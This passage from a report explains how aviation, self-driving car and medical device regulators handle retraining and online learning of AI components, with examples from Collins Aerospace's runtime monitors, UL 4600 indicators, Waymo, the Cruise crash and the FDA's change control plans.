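The corrections matter because small errors accumulate. To use invented figures, a sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s would put the GPS monitor 2 m out after 20 seconds. An acceleration error of 0.02 m/s² would put the inertial monitor ½ × 0.02 × 20² = 4 m out in the same time, and 16 m out after 40 seconds.

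A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager uses that monitor's estimate to issue one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The manager considers where the aircraft is now and where it would come to rest if it braked. Suppose the aircraft is 1 m to the right of the line, heading 3 degrees away from it, and brakes at 2 m/s². From 25 knots it needs about 41 m to stop and ends up 3.2 m from the line. From 10 knots it needs less than 7 m and ends up 1.3 m from the line. Slowing early therefore leaves more room to stop later. According to Cofer, it also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise, which avoids some unnecessary stops.

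A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data. Cofer uses it to decide when the aircraft can recover from a slow or halt command. The Collins GPS monitor still works if glare makes the network's camera unusable, unlike NASA's confidence model, which relied partly on that camera.

To simulate a defect, the team trained one version of the network only on morning images and had it steer at 16:00. They trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitor intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. The fault is realistic, since Fremont and colleagues also found that the taxiing network's performance depended on the time of day. The demonstration shows that the mechanism can work, but not how reliable it is, because neither Cofer nor Collins Aerospace gives the number of runs, the share of dangerous deviations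 that the monitors missed, or the number of unnecessary stops.

The bad networks resemble what careless retraining might produce. They do not represent online learning, although Collins said it planned to develop safety constraints on adaptation during operation.

The team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, and used another tool to check contracts between components. A hypothetical contract might be that, if the chosen monitor is accurate to within half a metre, the contingency manager always orders a halt before the aircraft gets too close to the edge. The team then built an assurance case about the architecture and exported it to AdvoCATE, NASA's assurance case software. The proofs are evidence of safety only while their assumptions hold. If a GPS signal bounced off a hangar and the error grew to 3 m, the hypothetical contract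 would no longer protect the aircraft, even though its proof would still be valid.

### Changing the network without recertifying the aircraft

The architecture follows ASTM F3269-17, a 2017 industry standard for keeping the behaviour of unmanned aircraft that contain "complex functions" within safe bounds. Cofer treats a learned component as one of these functions. He says the long-term goal is for the FAA to accept the standard's monitors and architecture as sufficient protection. An operator could then change the complex function and its sensors and avionics as operations evolved, without recertifying the aircraft.

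Whether that would be reasonable depends on how much the safety argument relies on the network. In simplified form,

P(accident) = P(network steers dangerously) × P(monitor and fallback fail when it does).

The table uses invented probabilities per taxi operation and a target of one accident in a million.

| Network steers dangerously | Monitor and fallback fail | Accidents | Meets target |
|---|---|---|---|
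| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| 1 in 100, after a bad retraining | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Every time | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | Yes |

In the first row, the aircraft meets the target partly because the network is good. The second row shows how bad retraining could undermine that argument even if the monitor stays the same. Only the argument in the last row would justify replacing the network without examining it, because it assumes worst-case behavior from the network. That argument could in principle also cover online learning, as long as the learning software cannot alter the monitor.

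That argument needs a lot of evidence. If engineers relied on testing alone, the monitor would have to catch about 3 million dangerous deviations in a row for them to be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in a million. Proofs can cover the monitor's logic, but not the reliability of satellite signals or brakes. The failure rate also has to stay below that limit for anything a new network might do. If retraining makes the aircraft swerve more sharply, the monitor has less time to react and is more likely to fail, even though the monitor itself hasn't changed.

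### Hazards the monitor cannot sense

The three position monitors measure where the aircraft is relative to the line. If a maintenance truck stops on the runway, an aircraft that follows the line perfectly will drive towards it, and none of these monitors will raise an alert. The same happens if workers close part of a runway and nobody updates the monitoring system's runway database.

Adding a monitor for obstacles would bring back the original difficulty, because software that recognises trucks in camera images is likely to be another neural network. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. They can for taxiing, where GPS supplies the right answer, but there is no equally simple source for a task such as recognising people on a runway.

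The fallback can also create risks. Stopping keeps an aircraft on the runway but leaves it in the way of landing traffic, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. For the second phase of the program, Collins planned to apply the architecture to collision avoidance, with a conventional avoidance function as the fallback. Cofer's diagram includes ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions by radio. If the network, the monitor and the fallback all depended on those broadcasts, none of them could detect an intruder with a broken transmitter.

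### Learned and learning systems at the FAA

In July 2024, seven years after that edition of the ASTM standard, the FAA still classed runtime assurance for learned components as a research topic. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* lists three questions for that research: whether the engineers designed the monitor's model correctly, how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe, and why the backup shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safe performance.

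The last question is easy to answer for Collins's taxiing aircraft, because a stopped aircraft is fairly safe but never reaches the gate. The question is harder for a backup that steers. If the backup can handle every situation, the network is worth having only for speed or efficiency. Otherwise, the safety argument needs other support for the situations the backup can't handle.

The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed during operation, from learning AI, which keeps changing during operation. A retrained network is still learned AI as long as it stays fixed while in use. The FAA avoids the terms "offline" and "online" because readers might think they refer to an internet connection.

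The designer of a learned system assures its safety before use. Existing performance-based regulations should be adequate for this, but the methods for complying with them are not, because DO-178C and similar guidance expect engineers to trace a design to its requirements. A company may retrain a system on data collected in service, but under FAA policy each new version goes through safety assurance again. The roadmap does not list which tests a company must repeat. It calls for methods whose effort is proportionate to the revision, and acknowledges that assurance work limits how often a company can update. If assuring a version took six weeks, a team that retrained every week would have to discard most of its versions. Reusing an old proof on new weights could shorten the wait, where a useful proof exists.

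If the operating environment moves outside the range that the designer considered, the FAA instead handles the problem through its continued operational safety program, as it does for conventional equipment. That program already uses data from aircraft in service, so it seems the most natural place for Denney and Pai's revisions between missions. An engineer could submit a revised barrier probability to the program without asking the FAA to accept an argument that changes in flight.

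Learning systems have no such route yet, and the FAA's roadmap offers no method for approving online learning. The FAA wants assurance of these systems to cover the learning process or be built into the operating environment. It suggests that this may require new regulations, perhaps with active monitoring or recurrent certification. It gives the work a lower priority and expected it to stay at the earliest stage of research for more than three years, until at least mid-2027.

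The FAA is more open to assurance cases in general. Its roadmap names the Overarching Properties, a framework that the FAA developed with NASA and industry, as a possible basis for arguments about AI. The properties are intent (the engineers have defined the right behaviour), correctness (the system behaves as defined) and innocuity (anything else it does is harmless). The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI, and a runtime monitor is supposed to protect it. But a company would make such an argument before approval, and the roadmap does not propose that software revise it afterwards.

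Until general rules exist, the FAA agrees on criteria with each company in project-specific papers and wants to start with projects where a failure would do little harm. It planned papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026 but gave no date for its more general advisory circulars.

### A draft standard without online learning

The FAA expects to rely partly on industry standards. The main candidate is a joint document from SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. Their AI committees, G-34 and WG-114, have worked together since 2019.

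SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA about the standard's seventh draft, describes a first issue limited to offline supervised learning. This limit is meant to reduce risk by preventing online learning. Aviation uses five design assurance levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those whose failure would not affect safety. Companies could also use the standard only up to level C, where the worst consequences of failure count as "major".

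A runtime monitor might help a network qualify under that limit. Safety assessors set the level according to how much harm a failure could cause, and a trusted monitor reduces the harm from a network failure. They would then demand more of the monitor, but a GPS-based monitor can probably meet those demands more easily than a neural network can.

Under the draft, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Engineers can document known problems in a qualified model, but there is no intermediate status for one whose probability of being safe has dropped from 95% to 80%. Software like NASA's confidence model could still be allowed, since a company could ask for approval of the whole mechanism, including the score, its threshold and the order to stop. But the model's decision trees were also trained on data, so they would probably need assurance under the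 same standard.

SAE International and EUROCAE do not explain in the presentation what engineers must redo after retraining a model, or how much existing evidence a company could reuse. A retrained version presumably needs its own evidence, since a model qualifies as a particular piece of software.

Progress on ED-324 has been slow. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more starting in August 2025. At that time, the committees hoped to publish in June 2026, but that month EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development.

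A second issue will cover further techniques, such as reinforcement learning. This would not by itself permit learning in service, because engineers can train a controller by trial and reward in a simulator, then freeze it before installing it. EUROCAE still has to report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, and its *WG-114* page gives June 2027 as the target for that report.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

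The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing guidance and rules at the same time. Its guidance consists of concept papers that describe the evidence it may expect. Its rulemaking began in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act.

| Date | Document | Scope | Status |
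|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Concept paper, Issue 2 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Published guidance |
| November 2025 | NPA 2025-07 | General rules for the same levels of automation | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had not yet responded by September |
| June 2026 | Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Comments closed in August 2026 |
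| Planned for 2026 | Second rulemaking proposal | Applies the general rules to particular areas of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |

EASA (2026) described the additions to the concept paper when it opened the June consultation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports on the progress of the rulemaking. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) gives the timing of the second proposal and reports that the 2025 notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning.

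None of these categories determines whether a component may learn in service. EASA's levels of automation describe how much people are involved, so an advanced system that runs unsupervised could use a fixed network, and a simple assistant could keep learning from its pilot. The names of the techniques describe how training works but don't specify when it stops.

EASA's own summaries also leave the matter open. In a paper for a September conference of civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes its approach as covering the whole life of a system. The evidence it wants includes performance monitoring, configuration control (a record of exactly which version is in use) and change management. It suggests that authorities ask how a company will detect worsening performance and drifting data after deployment. All of this would be useful in a dynamic assurance case, but the paper does not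 require one. It contains no rule on online learning and does not specify which evidence a company must replace after retraining. A retrained network would clearly be a change to manage, but change management is less specific than the FAA's policy of assuring every new version.

| Body | Learning in service | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, 2024 roadmap | Deferred to research | Assure each new version |
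| SAE and EUROCAE, 2025 draft | Excluded from the first issue | Not specified in the presentation |
| EASA, 2026 conference paper | No stated position | Manage the change; repeat tests not specified |

### Military testing

Collins Aerospace notes that the process for acquiring military aircraft refers to civil certification and its limitations. A military team that wants to fly a learned component may therefore face the same demand for complete specification and verification as a civil team.

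The Department of Defense was also preparing guidelines for testing autonomous systems, and Brat reports that NASA Ames gave input on a draft. He does not say what the draft required or whether the department adopted the advice, so his account is not evidence of a military rule on retraining or online learning.

On its Assured Autonomy page, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, expects the program's tools to be useful in commercial and defence products. The page is not a policy, and it does not commit military testers to accepting evidence from those tools. DARPA's sponsorship does not commit them either, since DARPA funds research and does not certify aircraft.

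### Participation, research use and approval

Officials and researchers have worked closely together. Staff at NASA Ames commented on draft guidelines from the FAA or the SAE committee, and Pai took part in the committee's meetings. *AI/ML Assurance* (Brat, Ellis and Brandt) lists feedback on draft guidance for runtime monitors among NASA's accomplishments, and a preliminary certification process for systems with learned components as a goal for 2024. This work gives the researchers some influence over future standards, but it does not mean that the FAA has accepted their methods.

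Brat also lists the FAA and DARPA as AdvoCATE users, but an agency can use such software to study an argument without accepting the argument as grounds for approval.

To formally accept a dynamic assurance case, a regulator might issue a certificate that cites it or name the method as an acceptable way to comply with a rule. EASA has shown that formal acceptance can come before general rules are ready. According to its 2023 roadmap, companies were already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. EASA does not connect those projects with DARPA's program or with assurance cases that change in operation.

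Neither Brat's closing summary of the NASA work nor the FAA's roadmap reports an approval that relied on a dynamic assurance case from the program, though a confidential or military approval might not appear in either document. In *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance*, Morris and Brat (2025) also doubted that a path to certification existed for AI-enabled systems of any kind. They proposed to help create one by recommending careful changes to existing industry standards. Those changes would have to reach a certifying authority before any aircraft could benefit.

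## Self-driving vehicles and safety cases kept current

Aviation's standard for learned components is still a draft, but robotaxis that use such components already carry passengers. Operators change the software often and send each new version to the whole fleet. Their safety cases must therefore account for retraining as well as new streets and weather. UL 4600, the main standard for these safety cases, covers both.

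### A threshold attached to a claim

UL 4600 is a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, first published in April 2020. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the standard prescribes no particular technology, such as laser sensors, and a company can skip items that don't matter for its vehicle. But the company must produce a safety case and monitor it with safety performance indicators.

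Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, count a measurement as an indicator only if it has a threshold that bears on a claim in the safety case. Smooth cornering, which may matter for passenger comfort, is not an indicator if no safety claim depends on it. A 1% miss rate on one camera is not an indicator either until someone works out how well that camera has to perform, given the other sensors. If an indicator's value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the argument has a flaw, even if nobody has been hurt.

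An indicator that stays within its threshold is only weak support for a claim, because the claim can fail in ways the indicator doesn't measure.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as unexpected activations of a backup system. UL 4600 does not let a company rely on lagging indicators alone, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. The standard also recommends comparing the two over time to check that the leading indicators predict the lagging ones.

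Some of its clauses are especially important for retraining. A company must record which product version produced each indicator reading, and before releasing a software update, it must consider whether the indicators need to change. These requirements keep the company from unknowingly counting the old network's good record as evidence for the new one.

### A pedestrian claim that fails without a crash

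Koopman (2021) gives "System avoids pedestrians" as an example of a claim. Three smaller claims, each needing its own evidence, support it: the system detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it can't steer around them.

Suppose a company adds numbers to the first of these (the numbers here are invented). Its cars detect pedestrians with a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The company claims in its safety case that each sensor misses at most 1% of pedestrians within 40 m. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian at most 1 time in 10,000.

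The company's indicator for the camera is the share of pedestrians that the lidar finds and the camera misses, with a threshold of 1% and an exposure of 10,000 pedestrians.

In November the cars start operating in a rainier city, where many people wear dark ponchos. The camera misses 180 of the next 10,000 pedestrians. If the true rate were 1%, the count would usually be between about 80 and 120, so chance can't explain 180. The lidar detected all 180 people and no car touched anyone, but the claim about the camera is still false, and the estimated rate at which both sensors miss a pedestrian rises to 1.8 in 10,000.

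*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* divides the response into changes to operations, to the vehicle and to the safety case. The company might first limit the cars to 30 km/h in rain instead of 40, which shortens the braking distance by 44% and leaves more room for late detection. Engineers then look for the cause, add images of ponchos to the training data, and test the retrained network before release. They also correct the safety case's assumption that people in the new city would look like those in the old one, and start a fresh count for the new version.

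If wet ponchos also scatter laser light, the lidar will miss some of the people the camera misses, and this indicator won't count them.

### When one incident is not a breach

A single car's experience provides little evidence about how often rare events happen. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. If the first one happens after 10 million km, the company has to look at the whole fleet's record before it concludes that the claim is false. A fleet exactly on budget would have at least one incident in its first 10 million km about 10% of the time, but two or more only about 0.5% of the time.

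So the rule that a breach falsifies the claim is a little too strict for statistical claims. It works when the threshold allows for chance variation, as a limit of one incident in the first 10 million km would here.

The more serious problem is coverage, because a car's safety case is so large that engineers can attach indicators to only some of its claims. A warning may also come too late for anyone to respond. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* proposes adding indicators that monitor the other indicators. One of these goes off when a loss happens without a warning from any indicator lower in the argument. It would show engineers that their set of indicators is weak, but only after the loss.

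Some evidence on leading indicators comes from human drivers. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of such indicators to a United Nations working group, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The test used data from a large study of everyday driving, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When used to distinguish crashes from normal driving, the gap to the vehicle ahead had an area under the detection curve of 0.883, the same measure used for Koutsoukos's airport monitor, and time to collision had one of 0.832.

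These scores are useful for sorting recordings, but they don't show how many false alarms a fleet would get, because normal driving is far more common than crashing. A robotaxi may keep a perfect distance from the car ahead and still fail in ways that people do not.

### How Waymo approves a release

Aurora Innovation, which runs driverless trucks, published the framework of claims for its safety case in 2021, so outsiders can read what it intends to prove. The robotaxi company Waymo has published less of its argument but more about how it approves software and how its cars perform afterward, which makes it the better example of a safety case that has to stay current.

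Waymo sorts hazards into layers covering the vehicle's hardware and architecture, its driving behaviour and its daily operation, with acceptance criteria for each layer. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) describes safety in this scheme as first a property that emerges during development, then an acceptable prediction, and finally growing confidence. A separate credibility assessment evaluates whether the claims, arguments and evidence are trustworthy.

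Before approving a new version of its driving software to carry passengers, Waymo uses test results and simulations to predict how risky that version will be on the road. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò and colleagues at Waymo (2025), describes the approval as an assessment of the residual risk of a new "release candidate", which suggests that Waymo changes its software in versions. Waymo's published safety papers do not appear to describe networks that learn while the cars carry passengers, so this is retraining rather than online learning.

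After release, Waymo monitors whether its cars meet the criteria used to approve them, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Failing to meet those criteria, entering a new city or operating in new conditions can lead to another review. Waymo's own managers make the decision, and no US regulator approves each software version.

Outsiders can check the method, but most of the thresholds and evidence are private. Waymo has announced outside audits of some of its safety programmes, but it does not appear to have published an outside assessor's verdict on the safety case for any release.

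### School buses in Austin

A problem with Waymo cars in Texas in 2025 shows why a breach matters even without a crash. Drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The Austin school district reported about 20 cases that autumn of Waymo cars passing such buses, many recorded by bus cameras. Waymo changed its software and in December filed a recall of about 3,000 vehicles, although it knew of no injuries. The district reported further violations after an update meant to stop them.

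In UL 4600's terms, the claim that the cars obey school bus signals was false, and a leading indicator could have shown this from the first few violations. The update introduced a second claim, that the new version had fixed the problem, and the same indicator showed that this was also false.

The best evidence came from the buses' cameras, though. A company whose indicators use only data from its own cars may not find out that it has breached them.

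### What the authorities require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

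The January draft's central requirement is that the system be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the manufacturer's main duties. The manufacturer must run a safety management system that auditors can inspect, submit a structured safety case, and report critical and significant occurrences once the vehicles are in service. It must also fit the vehicles with data recorders and show that its simulations and tests are credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks.

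This is closer to UL 4600 than to the aviation drafts because it combines a safety case before approval with monitoring afterwards, though the two are still only loosely connected. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding leading indicators and an explicit path from monitoring results to corrective action and a review of the approval. Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a guidance document on safety case structure and monitoring was due to go to the forum in November.

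How to regulate retraining is also unsettled. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities inspect how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, so that the company doesn't need re-approval each time it updates a model (summarized by GlobalAutoRegs). This would suit frequently updated fleets, but it would leave the company to judge whether each new version still fits the safety case.

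Japan raised a different difficulty with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from reading the camera images to deciding how to drive. Investigators have trouble seeing why such a model made a decision. The end-to-end design also weakens indicators like the one in the poncho example. If the model never produces a list of detected pedestrians, engineers have nothing to compare with the lidar data, and they lose the most direct way to measure the claim "detects pedestrians".

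The EU has had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022 (available on EUR-Lex, its legal database). Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety concept and test results before approval, and afterwards the manufacturer must send them specified data from use.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the government did not plan to have the full scheme running until the second half of 2027. Ministers will authorise vehicles against a standard at least as high as careful and competent human driving. TRL, a British transport research organisation, has proposed that manufacturers calculate monitoring indicators and that a separate regulator compare them with conventional driving and with the vehicle's own history. One purpose would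 be to check whether the vehicle still complies with the safety case submitted at approval. The proposal is not yet a legal duty, but it comes closer than the other schemes here to an outside check on a safety case that is kept current.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports, investigates defects and can order recalls, but it does not approve cars before sale. Under the 1998 treaty, the country is expected to start a process for adopting the new global rules in whole or part, or explain why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA is also rewriting its 2017 guidance one chapter at a time, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, and may include chapters on safety cases and monitoring after deployment. The guidance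 is voluntary, and comments are open until July 2027.

California has more direct power because its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment and can suspend them. A second agency licenses paid rides. In 2025, the DMV proposed requiring applicants to also submit a safety case. A company needs approval to expand the area where its cars drive, but not for every software change.

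| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Authority's role |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Voted in June; takes effect around the end of January 2027 unless too many countries object | Audits the safety management system and assesses the case before approval |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Adopted in June; each country decides how to apply it | Depends on national law |
| EU type-approval | In force since 2022 | Assesses the documents before approval, then receives data from use |
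| Great Britain | Act passed; full scheme planned for late 2027 | Will authorise vehicles and monitor them in use |
| US federal | Voluntary guidance under revision | Does not approve the case; can investigate and order recalls |
| California | Permits required; revised rules proposed in 2025 | Grants or suspends the permit, without approving each release |

The date in the first row follows from a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Countries have six months to object, and more than one-fifth of them would have to do so to stop the regulation.

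### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and the engineering firm Exponent to study the technical causes. Their report, published in January 2024, found that the car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact instead of staying put. A camera on the car could see the woman's legs the whole time, but the software stopped tracking her as a person.

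Cruise had not published a safety case with its claims and indicators, so the failed claim has to be reconstructed. It would have read roughly "after a collision, the car moves to the safest available position". That depends on two other claims, that the car has correctly identified the type of collision and that it has confirmed nobody is in the way. Both were false. If they had been true, the rule to pull over would have been reasonable, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to others.

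An indicator that counted people dragged by cars would almost certainly not have shown this beforehand. When Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of no such collision in 5 million miles is between 61% and 95%, so a clean record up to October would have been unsurprising.

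Leading indicators had a better chance of revealing the fault. Robotaxis have many minor collisions, often when another driver runs into them from behind. After each one, engineers could have compared the car's classification with the recordings and counted the errors. This might still have missed the fault, because a bump from behind doesn't test how the car classifies a person who falls in front of it, but tests with dummies could have checked that.

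A simpler measure would have been how often a car moved after a collision before anything confirmed that the space under and around it was clear. With a threshold of zero, the first pullover after a minor crash would have been a breach. Because the car would have been behaving as its designers intended, the breach would have indicated a problem with the design. This indicator is easy to identify in hindsight. To define it beforehand, somebody at Cruise would have needed to write down the claim that nobody is under the car, and doing so might have led them to fix the software without waiting for data.

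Koopman's own study of the crash also looks at the seconds before the impact. A careful human driver who sees a car about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane would slow down, even with a clear lane ahead. The robotaxi did not slow until the woman was in its path. An indicator could count how often the cars keep their speed beside a developing crash, a situation that probably comes up more often than a person being trapped under a car.

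According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. Staff tried to play a video of it at these meetings, sometimes over a poor connection, but didn't point out the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report with NHTSA, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

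Monitoring duties depend on companies reporting honestly, which no indicator inside the car can guarantee. UL 4600 recommends measuring a company's safety culture, but a company that hides a crash could also give itself a good score. The data recorders in the UN rules offer better protection, and Great Britain's Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or withhold it.

### How safe is safe enough?

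Koopman objects to how the car industry defines safety as well as to how companies check it. The industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a phrase that the UN and Waymo both use. *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) argues that a car meeting this definition is merely not dangerous enough for a recall, just as food can be "not poisonous" without being "edible".

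Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue against a simple comparison with human drivers, because a fair human baseline is hard to construct and a lower total can hide a transfer of risk. Suppose 100 people die on a city's roads each year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot (invented figures). If automated cars cut the deaths inside cars to 10 but raise those on foot to 40, the total halves. A safety case with a single claim about total deaths would show an improvement, even though twice as many pedestrians die.

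Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers in the same cities, and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If the benchmarks are fair, these cars have not shifted risk onto pedestrians. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it also publishes the underlying crash data.

The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers have about 1.26 fatal outcomes per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused fewer than one over that distance. Koopman proposes basing trust instead on sound engineering, feasible testing and a strong safety culture, with feedback from the road to handle surprises.

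Other replies are about the burden. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, defended UL 4600 because it makes a company structure its safety argument, but warned that nobody can design a vehicle from it. Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge (2023), in *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems*, report that most developers are reluctant to comply with safety regulations because they fear delays to deployment and liability after accidents. The researchers propose software that would predict unfamiliar dangers and update the safety argument as a car drives, but they had not built it.

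Waymo's 56.7 million miles also cover several years and many software versions, so the average could stay good for months after a release that made the cars less safe. If a new version had driven 1 million of those miles and crashed at twice the old rate, the overall rate would rise by less than 2%. Recording the version behind each reading, as UL 4600 requires, would separate the new version's crashes from the rest, but 1 million miles would produce too few serious crashes to judge it. The safety argument for each new release therefore has to rely mostly on leading indicators.

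## Learning systems whose changes are approved in advance

Waymo can send new driving software to its fleet without asking a US regulator first, but a medical device company normally has to make a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A device company that wants to retrain its software every few months would spend much of its time preparing submissions.

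In a predetermined change control plan, a company tells the FDA which changes it intends to make and how it will check them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release new versions that follow it without another submission.

### The law and the guidance

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers both high-risk devices, which need full FDA approval, and devices that need only clearance. For clearance, a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate.

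The U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* allows a plan for a cleared device only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes and remains substantially equivalent to its predicate. The first condition stops a company from selling an inadequate device on the promise of improving it later. The section also limits drift from one product to the next, because companies can't use a version changed under a plan as a predicate (U.S. Code). According to PolicyRisk's *Title 21, §360e–4*, the FDA can require a plan to include updated labels, performance checks and notices if the device fails to work.

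The latest guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and asks for three parts. The FDA named them in the December 2024 version:

- The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes the company plans.
- The Modification Protocol explains how the company will develop, test and release them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
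- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the guidance's flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission. If the plan lists the change and the company followed the protocol, the company records the change in its quality system and releases the new version.

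If either answer is no, the ordinary rule applies, which the FDA explains in a clearance letter reproduced in Innolitics' *Fibresolve (with PCCP)*. A departure from the plan needs a new submission if it results in a major change to the device's intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A small departure may not need one, but a company that skips a required submission breaks the law. Changes to the plan itself generally need FDA review.

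By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised over 1,247 devices that use AI, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. That total includes devices without a plan, so it does not show how many companies use one. Devices with an authorised plan can now be counted because the FDA's clearance database records whether each device has one. There appears to be much less evidence on how devices perform after an update under a plan.

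### Automatic updates and local versions

Under the guidance, a company must state whether its software will install updates automatically or with a person involved. It must also state whether every device will get the same update or versions will differ between hospitals or patients. The guidance allows all of these options, as long as the protocol covers them.

An automatic update can still be retraining, for example if software retrains a network overnight, tests the new version and installs it at 6 am. Online learning after every patient would be much harder to fit into a plan, because the software would have to finish the required tests before the next patient.

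Each locally retrained version needs its own test. In a hypothetical example, 200 hospitals each retrain a device on their own scans, and 40 of the new versions are unacceptable. If each hospital's test wrongly passes an unacceptable version 5% of the time, about two hospitals will use an unacceptable version. A hospital with few patients who have the disease may not be able to run a test that accurate.

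### What Fibresolve may change

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs and is hard to distinguish from more than 200 others. The software returns either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Specialists consider the result along with other tests, but they can't use it to rule out IPF.

The FDA first authorised Fibresolve in 2024 and cleared a version with a change control plan in November 2025. The plan, which FDA's *Indications for Use* summarises, permits three kinds of change:

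- a new model architecture
- new training data
- extra inputs, such as age, sex and lung function, provided that the software still uses the CT scan

The disease, the intended users and the patients stay the same. Each new version must perform at least about as well as the previous one, and Imvaria must check this using the same statistical standards as in the original authorisation. The summary gives no numerical limits.

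*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by Imvaria staff, gives some numbers for the first update. It describes a second version that combines the original neural network with a new one. The new network also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. If any of these is missing, the software uses the original network alone. The study describes the plan as part of the 2024 authorisation, but the FDA's summary presents it as added in 2025.

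### The test for a new version

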